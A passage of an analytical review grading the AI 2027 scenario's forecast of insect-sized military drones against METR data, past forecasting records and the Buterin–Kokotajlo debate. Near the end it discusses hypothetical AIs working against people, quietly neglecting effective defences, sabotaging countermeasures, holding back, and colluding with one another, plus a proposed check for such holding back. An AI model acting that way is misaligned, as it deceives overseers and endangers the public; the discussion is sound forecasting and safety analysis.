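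METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included every developer's models. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less finely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

| Estimate | Speed compared with before | Speedup due to AI, if it causes 80% of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main measurement | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Low end of METR's informal range | 1.3 | 1.2 |
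| High end of METR's informal range | 3 | 2.6 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| A jump at Mythos, then faster growth | 1.63 | 1.5 |

AI progress has sped up before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thinks factors other than AI doing research probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

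Before the report, even the most aggressive version of the team's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model for this mismatch rather than the measurement. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. That date relies on the far tail of a model that had just failed, and they rightly don't adopt it. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but these share much of the same Anthropic data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

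Still, a real acceleration is the best explanation, though AI's share of it is much less certain. METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate, and Anthropic warned investors in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July.

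### How other forecasters did

Most other forecasters predicted slower AI progress than *AI 2027* did, and most of their forecasts were too slow. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they were already at $100 billion in July.

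Todd also faulted his own forecasts. He had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it reached 94% by September. His median forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of the year, $225 billion, may be too high, though he still expects the result to fall within his forecast range. He and most others were right that AI would have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now.

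Company leaders were the main group to overestimate the speed of progress. Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18, or 33–100% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* is one of the most accurate forecasts in his comparison, with progress at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. But Todd took that figure from the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, so his ranking relies partly on the team's assessment of its own work.

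AI researchers made the worst miss. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. By the same calculation as before, that is about 17 times the forecast pace. Of the results so far, this one gives the most support to the view that the drones could come early, but a computer can try thousands of ideas for a proof in a day without building anything, while drones have to be built.

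Forecasters who already followed AI closely did much better over a single year. The AI Digest recruited most of the 421 people in its 2025 survey through X and its monthly newsletter, and half of the respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecasts were almost exactly right on a test of machine-learning research and on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 41% actual). They were too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 81% actual) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual).

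They did worse on questions about the world outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* also overestimated public concern. Cotra, who came third in the survey, described a similar pattern on the blog Planned Obsolescence, with forecasts that were a little too high for test scores and much too low for revenue.

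The participants with short timelines did no better than those with long ones. A good score on one year of AI progress is therefore weak evidence of who is right about superintelligence, and even weaker evidence of who is right about what it would build. The AI Futures Project also helped write this analysis.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* also has a reasonable record. Two years after it appeared, the owner of a website tracking its predictions reviewed eight of them. Three were on track: AI outperforming college graduates at knowledge work, the growth of computing power and better algorithms, and the huge rise in investment. One was wrong, as Aschenbrenner had expected freely available models to fade, but the best were only three to six months behind. Two were still open, including AI that can do an AI researcher's job by 2027. The last two were too far off to grade. One was an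 intelligence explosion, and the other was a decisive military advantage from superintelligence, which is where his mouse-sized drones fit.

The website's owner noted that every scorecard of this kind is biased toward concrete, near-term claims, which are the easiest to grade and tend to be about money and computing power. The strategic claims matter more but stay ungraded for years.

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster began with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It anticipated the spread of chatbots, models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on chip exports. He has since acknowledged that AI propaganda, a large part of the story, has been less effective than he feared.

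That is an impressive result for a five-year forecast and a reason to take his views on AI seriously. But people paid attention to *AI 2027* partly because the earlier scenario had done well. Many people published forecasts in 2021, and some of those who became famous were lucky as well as skilled, so their next forecasts will usually do a little worse. Both of his scenarios have also done best on software, and neither has yet been tested on small aircraft.

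### Moving the drones' date

The simplest way to use the pace multiplier is to stretch the scenario's whole timeline. The entry with the drones begins in January 2029, 45 months after *AI 2027* came out. At a pace of 0.75, those 45 months would take 45 / 0.75 = 60 months, so the entry would begin in April 2030. At 0.65, they would take about 69 months, so it would begin in January 2031. The entry covers a full year, so the table also shows when its last month would fall.

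| Pace | Superintelligence | Start of the 2029 entry | End of the 2029 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2027 | January 2029 | December 2029 |
| 0.9 | March 2028 | June 2029 | June 2030 |
| 0.75 | October 2028 | April 2030 | June 2031 |
| 0.65 | May 2029 | January 2031 | June 2032 |

For the drones to appear before the end of 2029, the pace must be at least 45 / 56, or about 80%, even if they come at the very start of their entry. The August range of 70–90% includes values above and below that threshold.

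In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo did a similar calculation for superintelligence. Assuming events unfold at 65% of the scenario's pace, they got mid-2029. They then moved the estimate to mid-2030 because they expected companies' spending on computing power and staff to grow more slowly. In the scenario, the drones come one to two years after superintelligence, which would put them in 2031 or 2032.

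Stretching the whole timeline evenly assumes a constant pace, which the November evidence suggests won't hold. If events moved at 0.75 times the scenario's pace from April 2025 to December 2026, they covered 15 months of the story, leaving 30 before the drones. The drones would then arrive in June 2029 if events matched the scenario's pace from now on. The same record can therefore support a date before or after the deadline, depending on whether the recent acceleration lasts.

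The larger problem is that the multiplier measures software, money and chips. Chip supply kept pace, which is some evidence that hardware can, but chipmakers were making more of designs that already worked and had buyers waiting. The insect-sized drones need better batteries, converters or artificial muscles that nobody has yet made, and the scenario has no gradable milestones for these before 2029.

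The AI Futures Project's forecasting model doesn't help here either, because it leaves out the automation of hardware research. Lifland and Halstead roughly adjust for it by hand, but only to estimate how much sooner more powerful AI would arrive, not how quickly that AI could develop a new kind of aircraft.

A more careful calculation would use one pace up to superintelligence and another afterwards. The scenario leaves 13 months between superintelligence and the start of the entry in which the drones appear. If superintelligence arrives in December 2027 as predicted, but hardware development then proceeds at half the predicted speed, those 13 months become 26 and the drones arrive in February 2030. At a quarter of the speed, they arrive in April 2032. So even a scenario that was exactly right about AI could be years off about the drones.

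The November forecast does imply a higher chance of early superintelligence, and therefore of the drones. The illustrative chain of probabilities gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Raising that to 60% increases the chance of the drones from 2.5% to 3.8%. The chance is still low because of the later steps in the chain, which none of the grades cover.

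## How accurate were earlier forecasts of small robots and autonomous weapons?

People forecast insect-sized military aircraft long before *AI 2027*, and many of their deadlines have passed. Those forecasts, along with others about larger drones, driverless cars and humanoid robots, provide a reference class for the drone prediction in *AI 2027*. Most of them expected the technology too soon, but some were too cautious.

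### RAND's fly on the wall

In late 1992, RAND held a workshop for the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, on technologies that could transform war within 20 years. *Future Technology-Driven Revolutions in Military Operations* (Hundley and Gritton, 1994) reports that one of the 93 participants' main ideas was a "fly on the wall", a flying sensor that would be a centimetre long, weigh one gram and be cheap enough to scatter over a battlefield by the thousand.

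The group estimated that the fly would need 30 milliwatts to hover. A battery that made up a third of its weight would store 530 joules, enough to hover for 4.9 hours or fly 80 kilometres. The group called these figures an existence proof rather than a design.

China's NUDT has since built a robot of almost exactly this weight. It draws about 400 milliwatts in its least demanding flight, 13 times RAND's estimate. At that power, its battery delivers about 112 joules, a fifth of RAND's estimate. The battery therefore lasts about 280 seconds, whereas RAND estimated 4.9 hours, 63 times as long.

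RAND's power figure of 30 milliwatts may even have been too low to be physically possible. By the formula for ideal hovering, a one-gram craft whose wings sweep a circle one centimetre across needs at least 70 milliwatts. To hover on 30 milliwatts, it would need a wingspan of at least 2.4 centimetres, even with no energy losses.

The workshop participants were right that keeping such a small machine stable and on course would be a major challenge. They also considered a "wasp" that would disable enemy equipment, but most didn't find the idea compelling. They asked why anyone would need it if the flies could find a target for an ordinary guided weapon. RAND's short summary, *The Fly on the Wall and the Jedi Knight*, describes adding a means of attack as "so challenging as to be questionable".

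The 20-year forecast period ended in 2012, a few months before Harvard's RoboBee was reported to hover while attached to a wire. No gram-sized robot has yet combined battery power, steering and useful sensors, so the forecast remains unmet after 34 years. By the same measure as for *AI 2027*, progress has been at most 0.59 times (20 / 34) as fast as forecast.

Other projects at this scale also fell short. In the 1970s the CIA built a gas-powered robot dragonfly, then abandoned it because it was too hard to control in a crosswind. In 1998 engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, began work on a robotic fly weighing a tenth of a gram. The military electronics association AFCEA describes it as a five-year, $2.5 million project for DARPA and the US Navy, with search and rescue among its intended uses. In 2013 Harvard's RoboBee became the first robot of about that weight to hover.

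The US Army began a ten-year programme on tiny robots in 2007. Barrie wrote in *War Games*, a Fox News column, that flying and crawling machines inspired by insects and other animals could "soon" help the armed forces. The programme produced much research, but no insect-sized robot that soldiers use.

### Aircraft that fit in a hand

Forecasts of slightly larger aircraft did much better. In *Micro Air Vehicles for Optical Surveillance* (1996), Davis, Kosicki and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory thought engineers could build camera aircraft with wingspans of 7.4 to 15 centimetres within two to three years. The RAND workshop had prompted their work. They wrote that RAND had expected flying machines with a one-centimetre wingspan to be feasible in ten years, but Hundley and Gritton give only the workshop's general horizon of 20 years. A grader who relied on the later account would therefore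 give RAND's forecast half as long to come true.

DARPA already had its own programme for aircraft no larger than six inches (about 15 centimetres) in any dimension by December 1997, when it selected six research proposals for funding. The aircraft were to send back live images, fly up to 10 kilometres and stay in the air for between 20 minutes and two hours. Smithsonian Magazine's *Microspies* also traces the agency's interest to the RAND workshop, so these forecasts are not fully independent.

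Newton reported in Flight International that DARPA spent about $35 million, largely on fixed-wing demonstrators, before it shelved the programme. The best-known result was the Black Widow, a 15-centimetre aircraft that could fly for 30 minutes and send live colour video, according to a passage from The Economist quoted in *I have seen a future, and it sees me*. It was flying by about 2000, so an aircraft at the upper end of Lincoln Laboratory's size range arrived only about a year later than forecast.

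The aircraft that soldiers received was much bigger. Aviation Week reports that the Black Widow led to a drone called the Wasp, developed versions of which went into operation. The version the US Air Force adopted has a wingspan of 72 centimetres, nearly five times the Black Widow's. A larger aircraft copes better with wind and can carry better cameras, which probably mattered more to its users than fitting in a hand.

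The Black Hornet eventually met DARPA's size goal. British soldiers were using the first version, about 10 centimetres long, in Afghanistan by early 2013. It roughly met DARPA's endurance goal but had only about a tenth of the target range.

Davis and colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory overestimated how much energy small batteries would store and underestimated how much power they would deliver. They expected small cells to store 800 joules per gram soon, but a typical lithium cell today stores about 540. They expected a power of only 0.35 watts per gram, and therefore thought batteries were unlikely to support hovering craft for some time. Small cells now deliver more than 3 watts per gram, and the Black Hornet and millions of toys hover on battery power.

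### Grading Kurzweil

The inventor Ray Kurzweil came closest to forecasting the drones in *AI 2027*. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described a 2019 in which "most flying weapons are tiny", some are as small as insects, and researchers are working on microscopic ones. For 2009, he forecast that unmanned aircraft would dominate warfare and that many flying weapons would be "the size of small birds, or smaller". The blogger Rad Geek reprinted the chapter about 2009 in *Claim Chowder* (2009).

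In 2009 the main American armed drone was the Predator, which has a wingspan of about 17 metres. By 2019 armies had smaller armed drones, but none the size of an insect. Kurzweil was closer on what drones would do than on their size. Drones now carry out most strikes in at least one large war, though about 15 years later than he forecast.

Several groups have scored Kurzweil's predictions, so they are also a good test of how consistent grading is. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the 2009 chapter into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the predictions they assessed, nine volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through another website, the figures were 30% and 57%.

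Kurzweil scored himself far higher, counting 102 of 108 predictions as correct or essentially correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* examines why his predictions are hard to score. One reason is that a word like "common" can mean that everyone has something or only that shops sell it.

Scores also depend on how a grader divides up the text. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 intelligent roads would steer cars on long journeys, but most local roads would still be conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got a point for predicting that most local roads would not change, even though his forecast about intelligent roads had failed.

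In 2020, 34 volunteers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. They rated about 24% as true or weakly true and 65% as false or weakly false. The graders disagreed a good deal. On the five-point scale, the standard deviation of the ratings for each prediction averaged 0.97, where zero would mean full agreement and 1.4 an even spread of answers. They were unanimous on only five predictions, most of them about virtual reality, and marked all five false.

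So the later chapter's predictions were less accurate, even though they had ten more years to come true. One reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil did much better on software than on hardware and biology. For example, speech recognition and machine translation had arrived, but computers built from carbon nanotubes had not.

### What larger studies found

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) tested five forecasters, using books, reports and a novel from the 1990s that described war in about 2020. They extracted 81 statements, including that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets and that front-line troops would have palm-sized drones that sent back pictures.

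Ten senior US Army scientists and engineers made 637 assessments. A technology counted if any country had tested a complete working system, sold one or used one in the field, even experimentally. The graders could give partial credit, but gave most forecasts 0 or 1. When graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti usually took the majority's answer and gave extra weight to specialists, rather than averaging the scores.

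The mean score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing, communications and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as a success, 36 of the 38 forecasts in the first group succeeded, as did 30 of the 43 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 200 comparisons. The gap shrinks but remains with a stricter threshold.

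These scores probably overstate how accurate the forecasts were. Some statements were easy to get right, such as that armies would make wide use of computers on the battlefield. Others contradicted each other, so one side was likely to be right whatever happened. For example, two forecasters expected combat aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles. The graders also scored the forecasts two years before the deadline, for an army laboratory that uses forecasts like these to plan its research.

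Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats. If a forecaster had written that a technology was possible provided research went well, the graders judged the claim that it would exist by 2020. The same treatment would remove the caveats from *AI 2027*'s drone forecast, including its main condition, superintelligence.

A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, summarised by Kott and Perconti, found a much lower success rate, about 38% for technology forecasts looking up to ten years ahead and only 14% for longer ones. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they defined success differently. Kott and Perconti checked whether a technology existed by 2020, while Fye and colleagues checked whether an event happened close to its predicted year. The margin was 30% of the time between the forecast and that year, so an event that came far too early also counted as a failure.

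Under that rule, the drone forecast in *AI 2027* would count as correct if the drones appeared between April 2028 and October 2030, because the middle of 2029 is 51 months after April 2025, and 30% of that is about 15 months. The 38% isn't a good estimate of the chance of this, because most forecasts in such studies are far less ambitious. Kott and Perconti's 0.65 isn't a good estimate either, since they would accept one tested system, while the draft question requires a thousand drones in service.

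Richard Albright's study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar split between kinds of technology. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright suggested that forecasters did better on computers because they could extend steady trends in cost and power that were already visible in 1967.

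### Roadmaps and "Slaughterbots"

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap* (2005) looked 25 years ahead and used "Moore's Law-style trends" to forecast progress in engines as well as in sensors, data links and processors. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but engines and batteries have never improved nearly that fast.

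Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* summarised the roadmap as a forecast that "near-sentient robots" would carry cargo, strike distant targets and fight other aircraft within two decades. "Near-sentient" is too vague to grade, but the first two functions arrived well within that period. An unmanned helicopter was supplying US Marines in Afghanistan by the end of 2011, and Reapers, larger successors to the Predator, have flown long-range strikes since 2007, though with remote pilots. Fighting other aircraft has taken longer. The XQ-58A Valkyrie, an American prototype designed to fly alongside crewed jets, first flew in 2019, and the first drones that the US Air Force designated as fighters followed in 2025.

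Congress was more specific in 2000, when it set a goal that a third of America's deep-strike aircraft would be unmanned by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. The armed forces came nowhere near the goal for ground vehicles and still haven't met it. Lawmakers may have chosen an ambitious date to make the Pentagon move faster, so the goal isn't quite a forecast.

In *Wired for War* (Brookings, around 2009), Peter Singer expected entirely new unmanned combat vehicles to reach the battlefield "soon". One example was the Gladiator, a $400,000 armed robot about the size of a golf cart, which the Marine Corps never fielded. Armed ground robots reached regular combat in Ukraine about 15 years after his forecast, and most of them are cheaper and simpler than the Gladiator.

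Other official forecasts were too vague to be proved wrong. A Pentagon official quoted in Gilmore's *Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned Systems* said AI "may one day" produce thinking machines. A US Air Force plan covering 2009 to 2047 predicted that software would eventually let drones find and attack targets without human intervention. If the account of the Chasiv Yar test is right, this took 15 years. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2009) pointed out that the idea was already old, since torpedoes homed in on the sound of ships during the Second World War.

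The best-known warning about tiny autonomous weapons is *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, released in November 2017. In it, palm-sized drones recognise people's faces and kill politicians and students. Russell says at the end that the film shows only what would result from combining and miniaturising technologies that already exist. He gives no date, so the film is a claim about what was feasible rather than a dated forecast.

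Paul Scharre, a military analyst and former US Army Ranger, replied a month later. He accepted that small autonomous drones were coming, but thought the film's story depended on several doubtful assumptions, including that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction and that no effective defence would exist. Russell and three colleagues answered that companies were already developing similar weapons, and that it would be too late to ban them if governments waited for proof of mass production.

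Nine years on, Scharre has been right that governments wouldn't mass-produce the weapon in the film. Russell was right that small, cheap drones would become a serious danger to individual people. In the Ukrainian city of Kherson, Russian pilots have used them to hunt civilians in the street. But those drones are steered by people and are several times larger than the ones in the film.

### Driverless cars and humanoids

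Driverless cars are a useful comparison because the vehicle already existed and most of the missing technology was software. Hundley and Gritton describe a Carnegie Mellon vehicle that had steered itself along a freeway for 90 miles by 1994 but took every exit it detected unless a person intervened. Kurzweil expected automated driving on nearly all roads by 2019.

Other forecasters were less optimistic. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. Six years later Google revealed that its test cars had driven 140,000 miles with only occasional human help.

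The test cars then made people overconfident about how soon a public service would arrive. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the technology within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix eight years later, in October 2020. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began offering rides in June 2025, with a small fleet in Austin and an employee in each car.

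Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has been one of the best-known sceptics. On January 1, 2018, he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space with dates up to 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) began his annual review of them. For many events, he gave only the earliest year they might happen. Such a prediction can fail only if the event happens before that year, so a forecaster who is always pessimistic will score well.

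Even so, Brooks was too pessimistic about taxis. He predicted that before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. People still advise the cars remotely when they get stuck, but on a plain reading, his prediction was wrong by almost eight years.

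Forecasts of humanoid robots have a shorter record. In August 2021 Musk said Tesla would probably have a prototype of its humanoid, Optimus, in 2022, and a prototype walked across a stage in September 2022. In January 2025 he said Tesla's internal plan was to build about 10,000 that year, though he expected the true number to be several thousand. Outside estimates of the number built range from about 150 to several hundred, so he was wrong about production by a factor of at least ten.

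### What forecasters missed

A list of failed predictions makes forecasters look as if they always expect too much, partly because it leaves out the developments nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this omission a serious gap in their own study, since failing to foresee a weapon can be as harmful as expecting one that never arrives.

The forecasts from the 1990s included drones that scout, jam radios and carry weapons, but hardly mentioned price. Small attack drones became important in Ukraine because workshops could build them from hobby parts for a few hundred dollars each. Few military planners expected a country to need millions of them a year.

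Drone boats were another surprise. *The Drone Revolution Revisited* (Center for the Study of the Drone, 2016) followed up on 36 military robots that existed or were in development in 2009. Only two were maritime, although by 2016 navies were working on many more. Ukraine later used explosive drone boats to drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea.

Some of the 81 forecasts were also too cautious. One forecaster expected that battlefield networks would lack the capacity to distribute images, but soldiers in Ukraine now watch live drone video in command posts far from the front. This error was about information technology, the area where Kott and Perconti found the highest accuracy.

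### Small size, production and hardware

The last column of the table shows pace, calculated the same way as for *AI 2027*. "Below" means that the event hasn't happened, so the figure will keep falling until it does.

| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened | Time allowed / time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-gram flying sensor with a range of kilometres (RAND) | 1992 | 2012 | Not yet | Below 0.6 |
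| Camera aircraft up to 15 cm wide (Lincoln Laboratory) | 1996 | 1999 | Prototype by about 2000 | About 0.75 |
| Robotic fly weighing 0.1 g (Berkeley) | 1998 | 2003 | Hovered on a wire in 2013, at Harvard | 0.33 |
| Insect-sized flying weapons (Kurzweil) | 1999 | 2019 | Not yet | Below 0.75 |
| A third of US ground combat vehicles unmanned (Congress) | 2000 | 2015 | Not yet | Below 0.6 |
| Driverless rides for ordinary people (Brin) | 2012 | 2017 | 2020 | 0.6 |
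| Driverless taxis with any pick-up point, 2032 at the earliest (Brooks) | 2018 | 2032 | 2024 | Above 2 |
| A million robotaxis (Musk) | 2019 | 2020 | A small service in 2025 | Below 0.3 |
| Humanoid prototype (Musk) | 2021 | 2022 | 2022 | 1 |

These cases are not a random sample. People remember dramatic failures, and some of the forecasts come from businessmen who benefit from sounding confident. The table can still help test some common explanations of why forecasts fail.

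One explanation is that forecasters are better at predicting what a machine will do than how small it will be. Kurzweil's weapons fit this well, and so does RAND's fly on the wall, since larger drones now give armies much of the battlefield view that RAND wanted from it. But forecasts of the Black Widow and of palm-sized scouts were right about size too. Most of the failures involve machines of about a gram or less. The first Black Hornet weighed about 16 grams, so the difficulty seems to begin somewhere between 1 and 16 grams, where motors and batteries get much worse.

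Prototypes also tend to arrive closer to their forecast dates than products do, as happened with Optimus and driverless cars. The Wasp is a more complicated case because its design became larger before it reached soldiers. Ukraine's attack drones are the main exception. They went into mass production quickly because the army needed them urgently and the parts were already on sale.

The difference between software and hardware has the best statistical support, from Kott and Perconti and from Albright. Driverless cars don't fit this pattern well, because their software was years late. A company can't remove the driver until the car handles rare situations safely, whereas a translation program can make a mistake without hurting anyone. Software that controls a physical machine may therefore be closer to hardware in how long it takes to develop.

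The drones in *AI 2027* would weigh a few grams at most and need new hardware, and two armies would have large numbers of them. Each of these conditions makes the forecast less likely to come true on time. The only precedent in the forecast's favor is the speed of wartime production, which depended on a design that already worked.

### Would superintelligence make the old record irrelevant?

All the forecasts in the table assumed that people would do the engineering, while *AI 2027* assumes that a superintelligence would do it. If a superintelligence can do decades of research in a few months, the robotic fly's ten-year delay hardly matters. Forecasts of what a superintelligence would build have no track record, because no superintelligence has ever existed.

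This is a strong objection to using the old delays to judge the scenario's pace. If the drones were certain to be possible and useful, and only the speed of research were in doubt, the record would be very little help in predicting what happens in a world with superintelligence.

Some of the old errors were about physics rather than how fast the technology would develop. RAND's fly was supposed to hover on less power than physics allows for a craft with centimetre-wide wings, and no designer could fix that without changing the size or the power. A superintelligence would make fewer such mistakes, but *AI 2027* was written by people and could still contain one. It gives no weight, range or flight time that would let anyone check.

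The record is also evidence of what armies want. The Wasp grew to several times the size of the Black Widow, and the Black Hornet has roughly quadrupled in weight since its first version. RAND's participants imagined a working robotic fly and still saw little reason to arm it. A superintelligence free to design any weapon would face the same wind and have the same alternatives, and might well choose something bigger. Even someone confident about the design therefore has reason to be cautious about the last step in the illustrative chain of probabilities, in which armies field the drones.

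If superintelligence doesn't arrive in time, the old record applies in full. Four of the efforts described here aimed at useful flying robots of roughly insect size: RAND's, Berkeley's, Kurzweil's and the US Army's. None succeeded by its date. A simple rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of success next time as

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2) = (0 + 1) / (4 + 2) ≈ 17%.

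The estimate from Laplace's rule is too high for the drone forecast. The rule starts from even odds and doesn't account for battery limits, and most of the four earlier efforts didn't require an armed machine or a thousand copies. The estimate does show that four failures alone are too few to rule out a success. The state of today's robots and the time left to improve them are stronger evidence against the drones arriving through ordinary engineering. The four earlier efforts had between five and 20 years, while an engineer who starts now has three.

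## If the drones were built, would the predicted harm follow?

In *AI 2027*, the insect-sized drone swarms of 2029 never hurt anyone, and biological weapons do most of the killing a year later. Its forecast of harm therefore depends on a broader claim, that people couldn't defend themselves against weapons designed by a superintelligence. Vitalik Buterin disputed that claim in a July 2025 essay. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong and answered it point by point.

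### Buterin's case for the defenders

Buterin accepts the scenario's timeline for the sake of argument, although he expects superhuman AI to take longer. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He thinks this contradicts the scenario's graphic, in which the world of 2029 can cure cancer and ageing. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings.

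Most of Buterin's examples concern biological attack. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, instant testing threefold, and stronger immune systems 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold cut, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop even measles. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would stop it, but a 10-fold cut would not. The inputs are guesses, but the method is sound because the effects of partial defences multiply. Buterin adds that a defence doesn't have to be perfect, because a good chance of failure might deter an AI that already has a lot to lose.

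He gives the tiny drones only two sentences. He writes that they couldn't deliver the sudden, clean victory in the story and that it is "intuitively much more clear how to symmetrically defend against them", but he doesn't explain why.

Some facts support his view. Unlike a disease, which spreads by itself, a drone has to reach each victim, and a very small one can't fly far or cope with much wind. Closed vehicles and buildings give some protection even if nobody notices the drones. But a defender may have to protect thousands of places, because an attacker can choose any one of them. Soldiers at a base would be much easier to protect than everyone in a city.

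Buterin also names three conditions for his defences to work. Local authorities must run physical security, including protection from drones, and must not all depend on the leading AI. That AI must be unable to hack all of their systems at once. It also must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody attempts a defence.

### Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo concedes that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could foil any particular method of attack, and that real events would probably be messier than the story, which his team kept short and simple.

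His main reply is that no such rival would exist. In his 2028 scenario, the leading companies absorb their competitors or drive them out of business, and the AIs that remain in the United States and China are all working against people. Defenders would have to ask those AIs for help, and the AIs could fund impressive-looking defensive projects while quietly neglecting the ones that would work.

He also doubts that a trustworthy rival could catch up. He writes that a six-month lead is "probably too big", because the stronger AI could think of an attack the weaker one had missed, or sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

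Even if France survived the first attack because its computers and power grid were secure, Kokotajlo says, it would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to Buterin for a different reason. If defensive AI naturally stays ahead, he asks, why did nobody build an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared? One example can't show how well armies would prepare, but it suggests that people often don't build a defence even when they could.

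Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on the industrial explosion, agrees with Buterin on timing. He thinks both a takeover and building the physical infrastructure for defence would take years, so being six months behind "seems fine". He also suggests a way to catch an AI that is holding back. Its developer could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own list, and treat any excellent idea that only the experts found as a warning. Davidson admits a company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble.

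Having several AIs might not help if all of them are untrustworthy. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, expects they could cooperate against people and share the gains. Davidson answers that one of them might do better by exposing the others in return for a reward. Neither has much evidence, because nobody has seen superintelligent systems bargain.

### What a six-month lead is worth

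The value of a lead depends on how long the weapon and the defence take to deploy. A defence arrives in time if

lead + time to deploy the defence ≤ time to deploy the weapon.

In *AI 2027*, 13 months pass between superintelligence and the start of the entry in which the drones appear. A rival that reached superintelligence six months later would have seven months to design and deliver a defence. That might be enough time to protect some military bases, but hardly enough for a whole country. If the drones took 26 months, the rival would have 20. Slow factories would delay the defence too, but filters, screens and larger hunter drones should be easier to make than an insect-sized robot that nobody has built before.

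Davidson's argument is therefore fairly strong for drones. It is weaker for a biological attack, which needs far less manufacturing.

The outcome also depends on whether the defenders have a powerful AI they can trust. If every leading AI has joined the plot, the length of the lead hardly matters. But the 2029 entry describes two rival armies, and China is only a few months behind the United States. Each side also has the bird-sized hunters, so the story already includes much of the symmetrical defence Buterin wants. Kokotajlo's replies plausibly explain how an AI could defeat humanity, but they give little reason to think tiny drones would decide a war between the two countries. Soldiers and civilians in countries without advanced AI would be far more exposed.

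A country's lead in a weapon also shrinks as other countries learn to copy it. A paper from OpenAI on AI and international security lists this among the main topics to study, along with the resources a country needs to keep up. For the drones, those resources would include factories for parts that no country mass-produces today.

### Do armies adopt AI faster than everyone else?

Other critics doubt that powerful technology changes the world quickly, even when it works. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want to reform such institutions rather than accept the delay, and they call resilience,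 society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

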